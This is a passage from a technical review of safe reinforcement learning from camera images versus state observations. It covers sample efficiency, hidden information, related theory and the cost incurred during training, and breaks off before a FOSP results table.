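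None of this means that images are easier to learn from than states. LAMBDA differs from TRPO-Lagrangian in its observations, but it also has a world model and reuses stored experience. Let $N$ be the number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a given reward within the cost budget. The comparison then combines two effects:

$$\frac{N_{\text{LAMBDA, images}}}{N_{\text{TRPO, state}}}=\underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{LAMBDA, images}}}{N_{\text{LAMBDA, state}}}}_{\text{effect of images}}\times\underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{LAMBDA, state}}}{N_{\text{TRPO, state}}}}_{\text{effect of the learner}}$$

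Suppose LAMBDA needs a tenth as many steps as TRPO-Lagrangian. Images might double the amount of data needed while the better learner divides it by 20, or images might multiply it by 10 while the learner divides it by 100. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the combined effect.

To separate the two effects, somebody would have to train LAMBDA on state observations. The original experiments with LAMBDA all used images, and Huang and colleagues classify both LAMBDA and Safe SLAC as methods for images only. This is a common gap in the literature:

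| Learner | Runs with state observations | Runs with images |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, recent data only (PPO-Lagrangian and similar) | Safety Gym, 10 to 100 million steps; CRAX, 500 million | CRAX and HASARD, 500 million |
| Model-free, with stored data (SAC-Lagrangian) | CRAX, 500 million, four tasks | No data |
| Safe SLAC (world model) | No data | SG6, 2 million on PointGoal2 |
| LAMBDA (world model) | No data | SG6, 1 to 2 million |
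| SafeDreamer (world model) | PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and a wider set of tasks in later work | Five tasks, 2 million |

The table omits PIGDreamer because it trains on images and state together. Only the first and last rows have entries in both columns, so we could measure the effect of images with the same learner only for PPO-type methods and SafeDreamer.

### SafeDreamer with both kinds of observation

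Huang and colleagues trained SafeDreamer on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, once from images and once from vectors. With vectors, it earned more reward at a lower cost than CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and several other methods. The model-free methods reduced their cost but did not earn much reward, which Huang and colleagues attribute to learning by trial and error from limited data.

This is good evidence that SafeDreamer works with either kind of observation. However, Huang and colleagues compare each version only with competing methods, not with the other version. They present the vector results as learning curves and don't state how many steps the two versions needed to reach the same reward, so the paper doesn't give a ratio of image data to vector data.

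The curves do not isolate the effect of using images, because some other settings changed too. The most important difference is how SafeDreamer estimates cost. With images, it has to learn a network that predicts cost from the latent state. With vectors, it reconstructs the predicted observation and calculates the cost from that, presumably by checking the distance to the nearest hazard. The vector version therefore gets some help with estimating cost, which is what makes safe learning difficult. It also had a stricter cost limit, 0 instead of 2.

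*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* doesn't fill the gap, because it tested SafeDreamer only with vectors.

### CRAX: one benchmark, three observations

The best-controlled comparison is in CRAX, a benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues. It runs on a version of the physics engine MuJoCo that simulates thousands of copies of an environment in parallel on a graphics card. On two of the three tasks in a speed test, CRAX reached about a million steps per second, while Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 on the same hardware. This speed makes it practical to train many agents for hundreds of millions of steps.

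Every task offers three kinds of observation. The default is a vector, which for the Point robot has 62 numbers and includes lidar and compass readings. The other two are images, one from a camera on the robot (egocentric) and one from a camera outside it (allocentric). The allocentric camera's position depends on the task. In Point Goal it follows the robot from above at an angle, and in Point Circle it stays fixed over the arena.

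CRAX has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues tested learning from images on Level 1:

| Task | Body and number of controls | What adds cost | Did any agent learn from images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal: reach goals | Rolling sphere, 2 | Entering hazards | Yes |
| Point Circle: orbit a fixed point | Rolling sphere, 2 | Leaving the permitted area | Yes |
| Point Push: push a block to a goal | Rolling sphere, 2 | Entering hazards | From the egocentric view only |
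| Reacher Reach: touch a target | Two-link arm, 2 | Moving the arm over hazards | No |
| Walker Pathway: walk along a path | Two-legged walker, 6 | Stepping in hazards or falling | No |
| Spider Lift: walk with some feet raised | Six-legged robot, 12 | Putting those feet down | No |
| Humanoid Height: walk under a low ceiling | Humanoid, 17 | Rising too high | No |
| Humanoid Velocity: move forwards | Humanoid, 17 | Exceeding a speed limit | No |

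The study used unconstrained PPO and three constrained methods: PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS. P3O raises a penalty on cost as long as the policy is over budget, and FOCOPS limits the size of each policy update while enforcing the budget. Each agent trained for 500 million steps with ten random seeds and a cost budget of 25.

The image-based agents received one 64 by 64 colour frame at a time. A convolutional network reduced the frame to 1,024 features, which the policy and the critics shared. Tomilin and colleagues applied the same random shifts as DrQ. The task, the algorithm and the amount of experience were the same for vectors and images, but the networks after the encoder differed somewhat in size.

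All four methods earned less reward from the egocentric view than from vectors, and less again from the allocentric view. Results also varied more between seeds, and the constrained methods had more trouble staying within the budget, especially with the allocentric view. Tomilin and colleagues plot the image-based scores without listing them. The scores from vectors, which the image-based agents failed to match on reward, are:

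| Method | Point Goal, reward / cost | Point Push, reward / cost | Point Circle, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 / 100.4 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 127.0 / 45.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 / 24.9 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 89.9 / 25.3 |
| P3O | 33.6 / 25.2 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 96.7 / 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 25.1 | 64.3 / 24.4 | 88.7 / 32.5 |

The constrained methods sometimes exceeded the budget of 25 even when learning from vectors, and learning from images made the problem worse. On Point Circle with vectors, all three methods were over the budget, and FOCOPS was over by 30%.

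### A lower score is not a number of steps

CRAX's image study shows how well agents perform after a fixed amount of experience, whereas a data ratio compares the experience they need for a fixed level of performance. Converting one into the other requires full learning curves, and the answer depends on the chosen level. Here is an invented case in which both agents train for 500 million steps:

| Target reward | Steps from state | Steps from images | Ratio |
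|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 million | 60 million | 3 |
| 25 | 50 million | 300 million | 6 |
| 35 | 200 million | Not reached in 500 million | More than 2.5 |

Any of these ratios would correctly describe how much more data an agent needs to learn from images. The last row may have no ratio, because the image-based agent may have stopped improving.

For Point Goal, the paper's other experiments give a rough lower bound on how much more data images need. In separate runs with vectors, PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 33.9 after 300 million steps and FOCOPS had 36.8, both about 99% of their rewards after 500 million steps. If the image-based agents were still more than 1% behind at the end of training, they would need over $500/300\approx 1.7$ times as many steps to reach those rewards. The true ratio could be much larger, since the vector-based agents may have reached them long before 300 million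 steps.

For the main vector-based runs, Tomilin and colleagues calculated reward efficiency, which is an agent's average reward over the whole of training divided by the best final reward that any constrained method achieved on the task. An agent that learns early scores higher than one that catches up at the end. P3O averaged 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian, although P3O's final reward was lower on several tasks. The same calculation for the image-based runs would show whether those agents learned slowly or levelled off early.

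### Is safe learning from pixels "largely unsolved"?

Tomilin and colleagues draw that conclusion in their abstract. Their experiment used 250 times as many steps as SafeDreamer had and more seeds than most work in this field. If an image-based agent still can't match its vector-based counterpart after 500 million steps, a shortage of data is probably not its main problem.

But on five of the eight tasks, even unconstrained PPO, which doesn't have to satisfy the safety constraints, learned nothing useful from images. Those tasks therefore don't show how hard it is to learn safe behavior from images. The failures fit PPO's poor results from images on tasks without constraints, though the failure on Reacher Reach is harder to explain this way because the arm has only two controls.

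Seeing only a single frame also handicaps the agent in Humanoid Velocity, where it incurs a cost for moving too fast, because a still picture gives only indirect clues about speed. The networks had no memory either, so they couldn't compare successive frames. In HASARD, the agents that kept their cost near the budget had a memory.

Tuning could also account for some of the gap. PPO's clip setting limits how far each update can change the policy. In a sweep over vector-based agents, Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on Point Push, and PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2 while its cost stayed at about 25. The image-based agents appear to have kept the setting of 0.3. Tuning the clip could easily affect the reward as much as the type of observation does.

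Finally, CRAX includes SAC-Lagrangian, which stores its experience and reuses each step about 16 times. Tomilin and colleagues trained it from vectors on four tasks, and it met the cost budget on all of them with rewards comparable to those of PPO-Lagrangian. They didn't train it on images, which would have been an informative test because the successful image-based methods without constraints, such as DrQ, also reuse stored data.

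"Largely unsolved" therefore fairly describes PPO-type agents without memory on CRAX's tasks, but it is too strong for the whole field. On PointGoal1, Safe SLAC, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer all learned from images to earn a good reward within the usual budget or a stricter one, in at most 2 million steps. That task is easier than CRAX's version, which has 12 hazards instead of 8 and a walled arena, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The obvious next step is to train a world-model agent on CRAX.

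### Why step counts from different papers can't supply the ratio

One might still try to estimate the ratio by taking an image-based step count from one paper and a state-based one from another. The trouble is that step counts vary a great deal even when the type of observation stays the same:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Milestone | Steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe SLAC instead of LAMBDA | PointGoal2, images | LAMBDA's final reward | 1.4 million against 1 million | 1.4 |
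| Safety-Gymnasium instead of CRAX | Ant Velocity, vectors, PPO-Lagrangian | Reward levels off | 1.9 million against 1 million | 1.9 |
| FormulaOne instead of Car-Racing | SafeDreamer, images | Nearly zero cost | 1.5 million against 0.2 million | 7.5 |

In the first row, from Hogewind and colleagues, both agents learn from images, so the ratio reflects only a difference between algorithms. It is rather uncertain because it is based on three random seeds. On CRAX's Level 1 tasks, three seeds gave an average margin of error of about 40% on final scores, though Point Goal was much more consistent than the harder tasks.

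The second row poses the biggest problem for combining results across papers. Tomilin and colleagues rebuilt a Safety-Gymnasium task as closely as they could, with the same ant-like robot, speed limit and cost budget, and trained PPO-Lagrangian in both simulators. The final rewards were close, but the agent took nearly twice as long to reach them in one simulator as in the other, probably because the simulators handle contact differently and the two PPO implementations differ in their details. If images doubled the data an agent needs, that effect would be hard to distinguish from the effect of changing software.

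### What ratio the evidence supports

No published experiment in safe reinforcement learning measures how many more steps the same agent needs to learn from images than from state observations. On Point Goal, PPO-type agents without memory probably need more than 1.7 times as many steps with images to get close to the best reward reached with state observations. On five other CRAX tasks, the agents learned nothing useful from images in 500 million steps, so no finite ratio can be given. In reinforcement learning without safety constraints, the gap varies similarly, from hardly any difference on simple bodies to near-total failure with images on humanoids.

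World-model agents need roughly 1 to 2 million steps to learn the simple navigation tasks from images, but how many they need from state observations is unknown. If images required ten times as much data, LAMBDA could learn PointGoal1 from state observations in 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes. That is possible, since the agent would receive the distance to the nearest hazard in every direction instead of having to learn to infer it from images, but the published results are equally compatible with images requiring only twice as much data.

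On most of the SG6 tasks, LAMBDA needed fewer steps from images than the model-free baselines needed from state observations to earn the same reward. The left-hand side of the equation above is therefore below 1 on those tasks, so the better learner must have reduced the data requirement by more than the camera increased it. At least on tasks like these, a designer who has to use a camera can expect to offset the need for extra data by replacing a method such as TRPO-Lagrangian with one that learns a world model and reuses its experience.

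## Is the difficulty the size of the image or the information it hides?

LAMBDA led the state-based agents except on PointPush1, where the evidence clearly points to hidden information as the reason it failed. Learning from images poses two separate problems. The agent has to extract a few useful facts, such as the distance to a hazard, from 12,288 numbers. It also has to manage without facts that the frame doesn't contain, because an object blocks the view, the hazard is behind the camera or a still picture can't show motion. A better vision network helps only with the first problem.

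### An opaque box and a transparent one

Suppose the box in PointPush1 is 40 centimetres wide and taller than the camera, which has a 90-degree field of view. From a metre away, the box blocks $2\arctan(20/100)\approx 23$ degrees. From 20 centimetres, it blocks $2\arctan(20/20)=90$ degrees, which is the whole view. The box therefore tends to hide the goal when the robot needs to steer the box towards it.

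LAMBDA stayed within the safety budget on this task, with a cost of 21.4 per episode, but its final reward was only 0.314. As and colleagues suspected that the box was hiding the goal, so they made the box partly transparent and trained LAMBDA again. This time it learned to push the box to the goal while meeting the safety constraint.

The frames in both versions were 64 by 64 pixels, so their size can't explain the original failure. If anything, a see-through box is more difficult to pick out from the floor, which would make decoding slightly harder. Excessive caution can't explain the failure either, because LAMBDA without its safety constraint also failed to learn the task with the opaque box.

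Pseudo-lidar passes through the box, which helps explain why TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 3.5 times as much reward as LAMBDA on this task. But PPO-Lagrangian, with the same pseudo-lidar, earned slightly less than LAMBDA, so detecting the goal through the box isn't enough by itself to outperform LAMBDA.

Safe SLAC failed on this task too, although its policy was safe. Hogewind and colleagues also blame the blocked view, because an agent pushing the box can't observe its surroundings and has to rely entirely on its latent state.

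The transparent box shows that hidden information was enough to make LAMBDA fail, but it doesn't rule out that decoding images also slows learning. LAMBDA might have learned the transparent version much faster from a vector than from images. Testing the effect of hidden information without images would require lidar that the box can block.

### Walking without joint angles

Hidden information doesn't always make an agent fail. In DoggoGoal1, LAMBDA learned to walk without observing any of the robot's twelve joint angles, and its average cost was only 11.4. Safe SLAC also earned a high reward with this robot.

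Both agents could probably infer the joint angles, because they calculate the latent state from past actions as well as past frames. If an agent has just swung a leg forward, that leg is probably still in front. Each stride also tilts and shifts the picture, so new frames help correct a bad estimate.

The goal in PointPush1 is harder to keep track of. The robot may well have seen it before reaching the box, but from then on it has to remember the goal's position and track its own movement. If its estimate of that movement has an independent error at each step with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the error in the goal's position has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}=10$ centimetres after 100 steps and 20 centimetres after 400. Errors in the robot's heading add to this, and the robot gets no new view of the goal to correct them.

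Short training sequences may add to the difficulty. Safe SLAC trains on sequences of 10 observations, which cover 20 environment steps with its action repeat of 2. LAMBDA's sequences of 50 observations cover 100 steps. If the goal stays out of view for longer than a training sequence covers, the sequence may not include both the moment the goal disappeared and the moment the agent needed to remember it.

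For a camera-based agent, the amount of missing information matters less than whether recent frames and actions can replace it. Agents apparently had less difficulty with twelve unobserved joint angles than with a single goal hidden behind a box.

### When every image identifies the state

Theorists can study the size of the image separately from hidden information. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the block Markov decision process for this purpose. In this model, the environment has a limited number of hidden states. Each state can produce many observations, but no observation can come from two states. There is therefore a perfect decoder, a function that maps every image to the correct state, but the agent has to learn it without ever observing the states.

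Suppose a robot turns left or right at a junction and then receives a camera frame. The floor has a random texture, so the same frame almost never occurs twice. An agent that treated every frame as a new state would learn nothing it could reuse. Each frame consists of 12,288 numbers with 256 possible brightness levels each, so there are $256^{12{,}288}$ possible frames, a number with 29,593 digits.

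Du and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem in three stages:

1. It trains a function to predict, from the new frame, which earlier state and action led to it. For every frame from the left-hand corridor, the best prediction is "turned left", whatever the texture.
2. It groups frames with similar predictions. Each group represents one hidden state.
3. It finds a way to reach each of these states, then explores one step further from there and repeats the process.

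For environments with deterministic transitions, they prove that with high probability the algorithm can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one using at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(M^2A^2H\log|\mathcal G|+\frac{MAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes. Here $M$ is the largest number of hidden states at any time step, $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ is the length of an episode and $\mathcal G$ is the set of candidate functions for stage 1. The symbol $\tilde O$ means that the formula omits constants and some logarithmic factors. The number of pixels does not appear in it.

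With 3 hidden states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million candidate functions, the first term is $9\times16\times10\times\ln(10^6)\approx 19{,}900$. A sharper camera doesn't change this term if the same candidates still include a correct one. In practice, larger images may require a more complex network, but the term grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With a trillion candidates instead of a million, it doubles to about 39,800. The second term, which accounts for estimating rewards, doesn't depend on the images.

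Learning takes more data when transitions are random. The bound then depends also on how easily the algorithm can distinguish states by what led to them, and on the probability of reaching the state that is hardest to reach. Halving that probability multiplies the data needed for stage 1 by at least eight. This matters for safety because the states that cause harm may be rare.

The theorem can't be used to predict how many steps LAMBDA needs in Safety Gym, where positions are continuous and the layout changes every episode. Dividing a floor of 4 by 4 metres into 10-centimetre squares gives 1,600 positions for each hazard. Eight hazards then have about $1{,}600^8\approx 4\times10^{25}$ possible arrangements, so a bound that grows with the number of hidden states is too large to be useful. A neural network can learn that similar behaviour works in most of these arrangements, but the theorem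 doesn't cover this generalisation.

Du and colleagues also tested their decoding algorithm on simulated combination locks, in which only $2^H$ of the $4^H$ possible action sequences can earn a reward. With 15 steps, that is one sequence in 32,768. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that explored by occasionally choosing random actions. Even with the true state at every step, Q-learning couldn't solve locks with 15 or more steps in 100,000 episodes. The decoding algorithm did far better from noisy observations because it explored systematically. The observations were short vectors rather than real images, but the result is another reason not to attribute every difference between two agents to what they observe.

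The general version of this algorithm estimates the transition probabilities between the hidden states, so it learns a simple latent world model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) presents a model-free algorithm, BRIEE, that doesn't learn one. The number of samples BRIEE needs is also polynomial in the number of hidden states, actions and steps, and doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. This suggests that a world model is helpful but not necessary for handling large images, which fits the success of DrQ.

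### When images hide the state

Learning can take many more episodes when observations don't identify the state. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, restate a theorem from earlier work about a lock whose observations reveal nothing until the last step. At each step, the lock is in either a good or a bad state, and one wrong action makes it bad for the rest of the episode. Any algorithm needs at least $A^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes to find a reasonably good policy with probability one half, where $A$ is the number of actions and the exponent grows at least in proportion to the episode length $H$.

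Suppose a robot has to make ten turns, with four options each time, and only one of the $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences leads to the goal. If every frame looks the same until the end, the robot has to try 524,288 sequences, one per episode, for an even chance of finding the right one. If each frame showed whether the last turn was correct, the robot would need at most 31 episodes, with three wrong attempts at each of the ten turns and then one successful run. Neither number depends on how many pixels the image has.

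Images from real cameras usually contain some information about the hidden state. Liu and colleagues measure how much by taking the smallest singular value, $\alpha$, of a matrix that lists the probability of each observation in each hidden state. This value is zero if two different mixtures of states produce the same distribution of observations. They call a problem weakly revealing if $\alpha$ is above zero at every step.

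For example, a hazard may be hidden behind a box, and a dark patch at the edge of the frame is a clue. The patch appears with probability $p$ if there is a hazard and $1-p$ if there isn't. The matrix is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}p&1-p\\1-p&p\end{pmatrix}$$

and for $p\ge 0.5$ its smallest singular value is $\alpha=2p-1$. If the hazard stays where it is and each frame is an independent clue, the number of frames needed to tell the two cases apart with an error rate of roughly 2% is about $16p(1-p)/\alpha^2$:

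| Probability that the clue is correct | α | Frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 96 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm can learn a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in a weakly revealing problem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of episodes is at least

$$\mathrm{poly}\!\left(S,A,O,H,\tfrac1\alpha,\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

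where $S$ is the number of hidden states and $O$ is the number of possible observations. The exponential growth with $H$ is gone, but the data requirement increases as $\alpha$ gets smaller. They also prove that some dependence on $1/\alpha$ is unavoidable.

The algorithm keeps every model of the environment that fits the data almost as well as the best one, then follows the policy with the highest predicted reward under any of them. It needs few samples but a lot of computing time, so nobody could simply run it on Safety Gym.

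The result also has an important limitation for cameras because its bound includes $O$, which can be the 29,593-digit number from earlier for 64 by 64 colour frames. This theorem allows hidden states but assumes a manageable number of observations. The block theorem can handle large images, provided each one identifies the state. Neither theorem covers PointPush1, whose images are large and also hide the goal.

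Sometimes an agent has to act to find out what is hidden. The robot in PointPush1, for example, could back away from the box and look for the goal. Liu and colleagues extend their result to problems in which $m$ consecutive observations reveal the state, but prove that the number of samples can then grow as $A^{m-1}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With four actions, this factor is 16 for $m=3$ and 262,144 for $m=10$. These are worst cases, but they may help explain why a short glance around is much easier to learn than a long search.

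### Remembering, or training with the true state

The information an agent needs may also be in its earlier observations, for example if the robot saw the goal before it reached the box. Song and colleagues discuss problems in which the last $L$ observations and actions together identify the state. In the worst case, an agent without access to the true state needs on the order of $A^L$ samples. If the learning algorithm receives the true state during training, a polynomial number is enough, but that polynomial again includes the number of possible observations.

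This is a strong theoretical argument for using privileged information when the agent has to remember something for a long time. It is weaker for Doggo, whose recent movements probably reveal most of what the agent needs. It also doesn't apply to facts that the deployed agent cannot infer.

Song and colleagues also doubt that a few frames identify the state exactly in practice. In three simulated walking and running tasks, networks trained to predict the state from images kept making errors, especially early in an episode. The researchers acknowledge that the errors could also come from the networks or their training. Still, the errors are a reason to be careful about applying the block theorem, even to tasks where nothing obviously obstructs the camera.

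A few extra sensors may not provide the same guarantee as the full state. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, study an agent that can query part of the state while it acts. They prove that, in general, the agent can still need exponentially many samples unless it gets the full state. They also identify two classes of problems in which partial information is enough. A laboratory that can measure only part of the state is therefore relying on its task having a helpful structure.

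The case for a world model is less direct, because a recurrent model-free agent might also learn to remember the goal. SafeDreamer learned PointPush1 from images without privileged information, so a good latent world model can apparently handle the box. However, its version of the box had a gap, which may have made the box easier to steer or left part of the view unblocked.

### Theory with a cost constraint

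None of the theorems above includes a cost budget. Recent work has extended the theory to constrained problems, mainly those where each observation identifies the state. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a small number of unknown features determines the transition probabilities, which includes constrained block Markov decision processes as a special case.

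The algorithm learns the features while a Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint. Learning them requires some random actions, which may break the constraint. In round $k$, the algorithm explores with probability $k^{-p}$. Over $K$ rounds, the learned policies can violate the constraint by a total on the order of $K^{1/2+p}$, and exploration can add another $K^{1-p}$. The two terms are equal when $p=1/4$, which gives a total on the order of $K^{3/4}$. The same bound applies to the lost reward, and neither bound depends on the number of possible states or images.

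The average shortfall per round is then on the order of $K^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. When Zhou and colleagues count only the learned policies and set $p=0$, the total is on the order of $\sqrt K$, and halving the average takes 4 times as many rounds. In this total, rounds that do better than the constraint requires can offset rounds that break it. The guarantee also doesn't make any individual training episode safe.

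*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same $K^{3/4}$ rate with a model-free algorithm, which further supports the view that large observations don't require a world model. Its total leaves out the extra steps the algorithm takes to collect data for learning the features, and Zhou and colleagues' bounds also leave out part of this data collection. The rates therefore can't be read as counts of environment steps.

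When the camera hides part of the state, even an agent with unlimited data may earn less reward. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a small example with a cost limit of about 0.692. With the state fully observable, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 4.162 at a cost of 0.692. An approximately optimal policy for the partially observable version earns 3.426, about 18% less, at a cost of 0.684. In the paper's learning experiments, the gap between partial and full observability shrank as the agent received a longer history. If an image-based agent levels off below a state-based one, hidden information may explain some of the difference. A longer memory or a better-placed camera could reduce that part, but more training could not.

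## Does learning from fewer samples mean less harm in training?

Every training step gives the robot another chance to hit something, so an agent that needs fewer steps should do less harm while it learns. But the total also depends on how dangerous each step is:

$$C=\rho_c\times N$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of training, $\rho_c$ is the cost rate and $N$ is the number of environment steps. An agent that needs half as many steps but incurs three times as much cost per step does 50% more harm.

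### A higher rate and a lower total

On PointGoal1, LAMBDA had a cost rate of 0.034 over 1 million steps, for a total cost of 34,000. As and colleagues list only a normalised cost rate for TRPO-Lagrangian, 0.405 compared with 0.483 for LAMBDA. Both figures are divided by the same PPO reference, so TRPO-Lagrangian's actual rate was about $0.034\times0.405/0.483\approx0.0285$. Over the 10 million steps of the original Safety Gym runs, that comes to a total cost of about 285,000. LAMBDA therefore did about 19% more harm per step but about an eighth as much in total.

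This calculation assumes that the rate of 0.0285 holds for all 10 million steps, although it may come from a run of only 1 million. If TRPO-Lagrangian averaged its budget of 25 per episode after the first million steps, its total cost would be about 254,000. To match LAMBDA's total, it would need to average 0.6 per episode over the remaining 9,000 episodes, which is very unlikely because it relaxes its penalty whenever cost falls below 25.

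It also matters when training stops. After 1 million steps, TRPO-Lagrangian would have a total of only 28,500, less than LAMBDA's. But its normalised reward in the same table is 0.51, compared with 1.077 for LAMBDA, so it would have done slightly less harm and learned less than half as much. TRPO-Lagrangian's total overtakes LAMBDA's after about 1.2 million steps. The same calculation works for the other SG6 tasks:

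| Task | LAMBDA's steps | LAMBDA's cost rate | TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate | LAMBDA's total cost | Steps at which TRPO-Lagrangian reaches that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 0.034 | 0.029 | 34,000 | 1.2 million |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 0.043 | 0.057 | 43,000 | 0.8 million |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 0.036 | 0.027 | 36,000 | 1.3 million |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.017 | 0.017 | 34,000 | 2.0 million |
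| PointButton1 | 2 million | 0.038 | 0.028 | 76,000 | 2.7 million |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 0.046 | 0.037 | 92,000 | 2.5 million |

On every task, TRPO-Lagrangian does more harm than LAMBDA if it trains for more than about 1.35 times as many steps. On most tasks, it needed substantially more steps than LAMBDA to earn the same reward, so LAMBDA's efficiency probably reduced the harm. The exception is PointPush1, where LAMBDA incurred 34,000 units of cost without learning the task.

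The comparison can't show whether images themselves make training more harmful. TRPO-Lagrangian used pseudo-lidar and LAMBDA used a camera, and nobody has published LAMBDA's cost rate with state observations.

Sample efficiency is one of two factors in the harm done during training, and the two can conflict. Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer's background version could work with a cost limit of zero on some tasks, but it then needed more data to converge.

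Harm after training can also outweigh harm during it. LAMBDA's final policy on PointGoal1 still had a cost of 11.2 per episode, so about 3,000 episodes of use would add another 34,000 units of cost. For a robot that will work for years, a lower final cost may justify a longer training run.

### Why cost gets harder to learn

As an agent becomes safer, it has fewer harmful steps to learn from. LAMBDA incurred a cost on about one step in 29 while training on PointGoal1, and its final policy did so on about one in 89. SafeDreamer's final cost in FormulaOne was 0.43 per episode, or about one unit of cost per 2,300 steps. A network trained on such data can be right almost all the time by predicting that no step is harmful.

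A replay buffer helps because it keeps the early collisions. But the policy was still poorly trained then and may have driven straight through hazards, so those collisions may lack the precise information about a hazard's edge that a careful policy requires.

The imbalance is probably worse with images. With pseudo-lidar, a high reading in the hazard ring means a hazard is close, whatever its direction, so a few collisions may be enough to learn the rule. In camera frames, a hazard can appear in many places and at many sizes, and the network has to learn to recognize the danger in all these views from the same few collisions.

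LAMBDA's cost predictor is a classifier that outputs the probability $p$ that a step is unsafe, and its loss gives unsafe steps extra weight. With a weight of $w$, such a loss has the form

$$-\big[w\,c\ln p+(1-c)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

Suppose the classifier can't tell apart a group of similar frames, of which a fraction $q$ are unsafe. The loss is smallest when it outputs

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

If 2% of similar frames are unsafe, the output is 0.02 with a weight of 1, 0.17 with a weight of 10 and 0.51 with a weight of 50. Reweighting makes the agent overestimate the risk in ambiguous situations, which may prevent collisions but can also make it too cautious. Reweighting adds no information about which of the similar frames are unsafe.

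In SafeDreamer's ablation, a higher weight on unsafe steps seemed to help, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it lets the cost model converge faster. They advise tuning the weight for each environment, which makes sense if too high a weight causes false alarms.

SafeDreamer's safety critic has a related problem: its targets are usually near zero but occasionally large. Huang and colleagues compress the targets with $\ln(x+1)$ for positive $x$, which turns a target of 1 into 0.69 and a target of 100 into 4.6. The critic then predicts probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number. This keeps a few large targets from dominating its training.

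*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests imbalance more directly, by training agents on recorded PointGoal2 data with different proportions of safe and unsafe episodes. Mostly safe data produced aggressive policies with high rewards and frequent violations, while mostly unsafe data produced policies that were too cautious to explore. Cao and colleagues attribute both failures to a world model that predicts cost poorly when its training data is unbalanced.

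### From a missed cost to a real collision

An agent that trains on imagined rollouts relies on its cost predictor to learn which actions are unsafe. Suppose a shortcut earns 3 extra units of reward but spends 10 steps in a hazard, and the Lagrange multiplier is 0.6. The shortcut's true effect on the score is $3-0.6\times10=-3$, so the agent should avoid it. If the model gives each of the 10 steps only a 5% probability of being unsafe, the predicted effect is $3-0.6\times0.5=+2.7$. The policy then learns to take the shortcut, and nothing reveals the error until the real robot enters the hazard.

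LAMBDA is especially vulnerable to such errors because it also updates its multiplier from imagined cost. A hazard that the model misses makes the shortcut look safe and keeps the general penalty on cost too low. Safe SLAC and the OSRP-Lag version of SafeDreamer adjust their multipliers using the real cost of each episode, so their penalties rise after a collision even if the model didn't predict it. But a higher multiplier doesn't identify which part of the route was dangerous. The model has to learn that from the recorded collision, so correcting a missed hazard usually takes at least one real accident.

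As and colleagues suggest giving the agent prior knowledge of which states incur a cost, so that it could in principle learn to satisfy the constraint entirely from imagined experience, without real violations. They leave open how to build this knowledge into the world model. Even with a perfect cost function, the agent could still violate the constraint if the model predicted the robot's position wrongly.

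### Starting from recorded data

The agent can also learn from collisions in existing records. Cao and colleagues built FOSP on the kind of world model SafeDreamer uses and trained it first on recorded data (offline), then by acting in the environment (online).

In the offline stage, the policy learns to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. This discourages actions that the dataset doesn't cover, whose value the critics may badly overestimate. A separate network estimates $u$, the probability that the policy will break the constraint at some point from the current state on. The weight on a recorded action is

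$$w=(1-u)\,e^{\beta_1A^r}+u\,e^{-\beta_2A^c}$$

where $A^r$ and $A^c$ measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average action. Cao and colleagues set $\beta_1=\beta_2=10$. For an action with $A^r=A^c=0.1$, the weight is about 2.5 when $u=0.1$ and 0.6 when $u=0.9$. The policy therefore imitates this profitable but risky action about four times as strongly when a violation is unlikely.

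In the online stage, FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a new one alongside it. Both policies propose an action at every step, and FOSP picks one of the two actions at random, with a higher probability for the one with the better balance of estimated reward and cost. In an ablation, this arrangement made the switch from offline to online training more stable than fine-tuning the original policy directly.

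How strongly FOSP favours the better action is less clear. Its formula divides the difference in estimated value by a temperature, which the settings list as 10. Read literally, the formula gives at most about a 55% chance of picking the better action, but the code may multiply by the temperature instead.

The dataset for each simulated task contained 600 episodes, a third each from a random policy, a SafeDreamer policy and an unconstrained DreamerV3 policy. FOSP then trained online for 500,000 steps, using camera images. These are the average results over five seeds:

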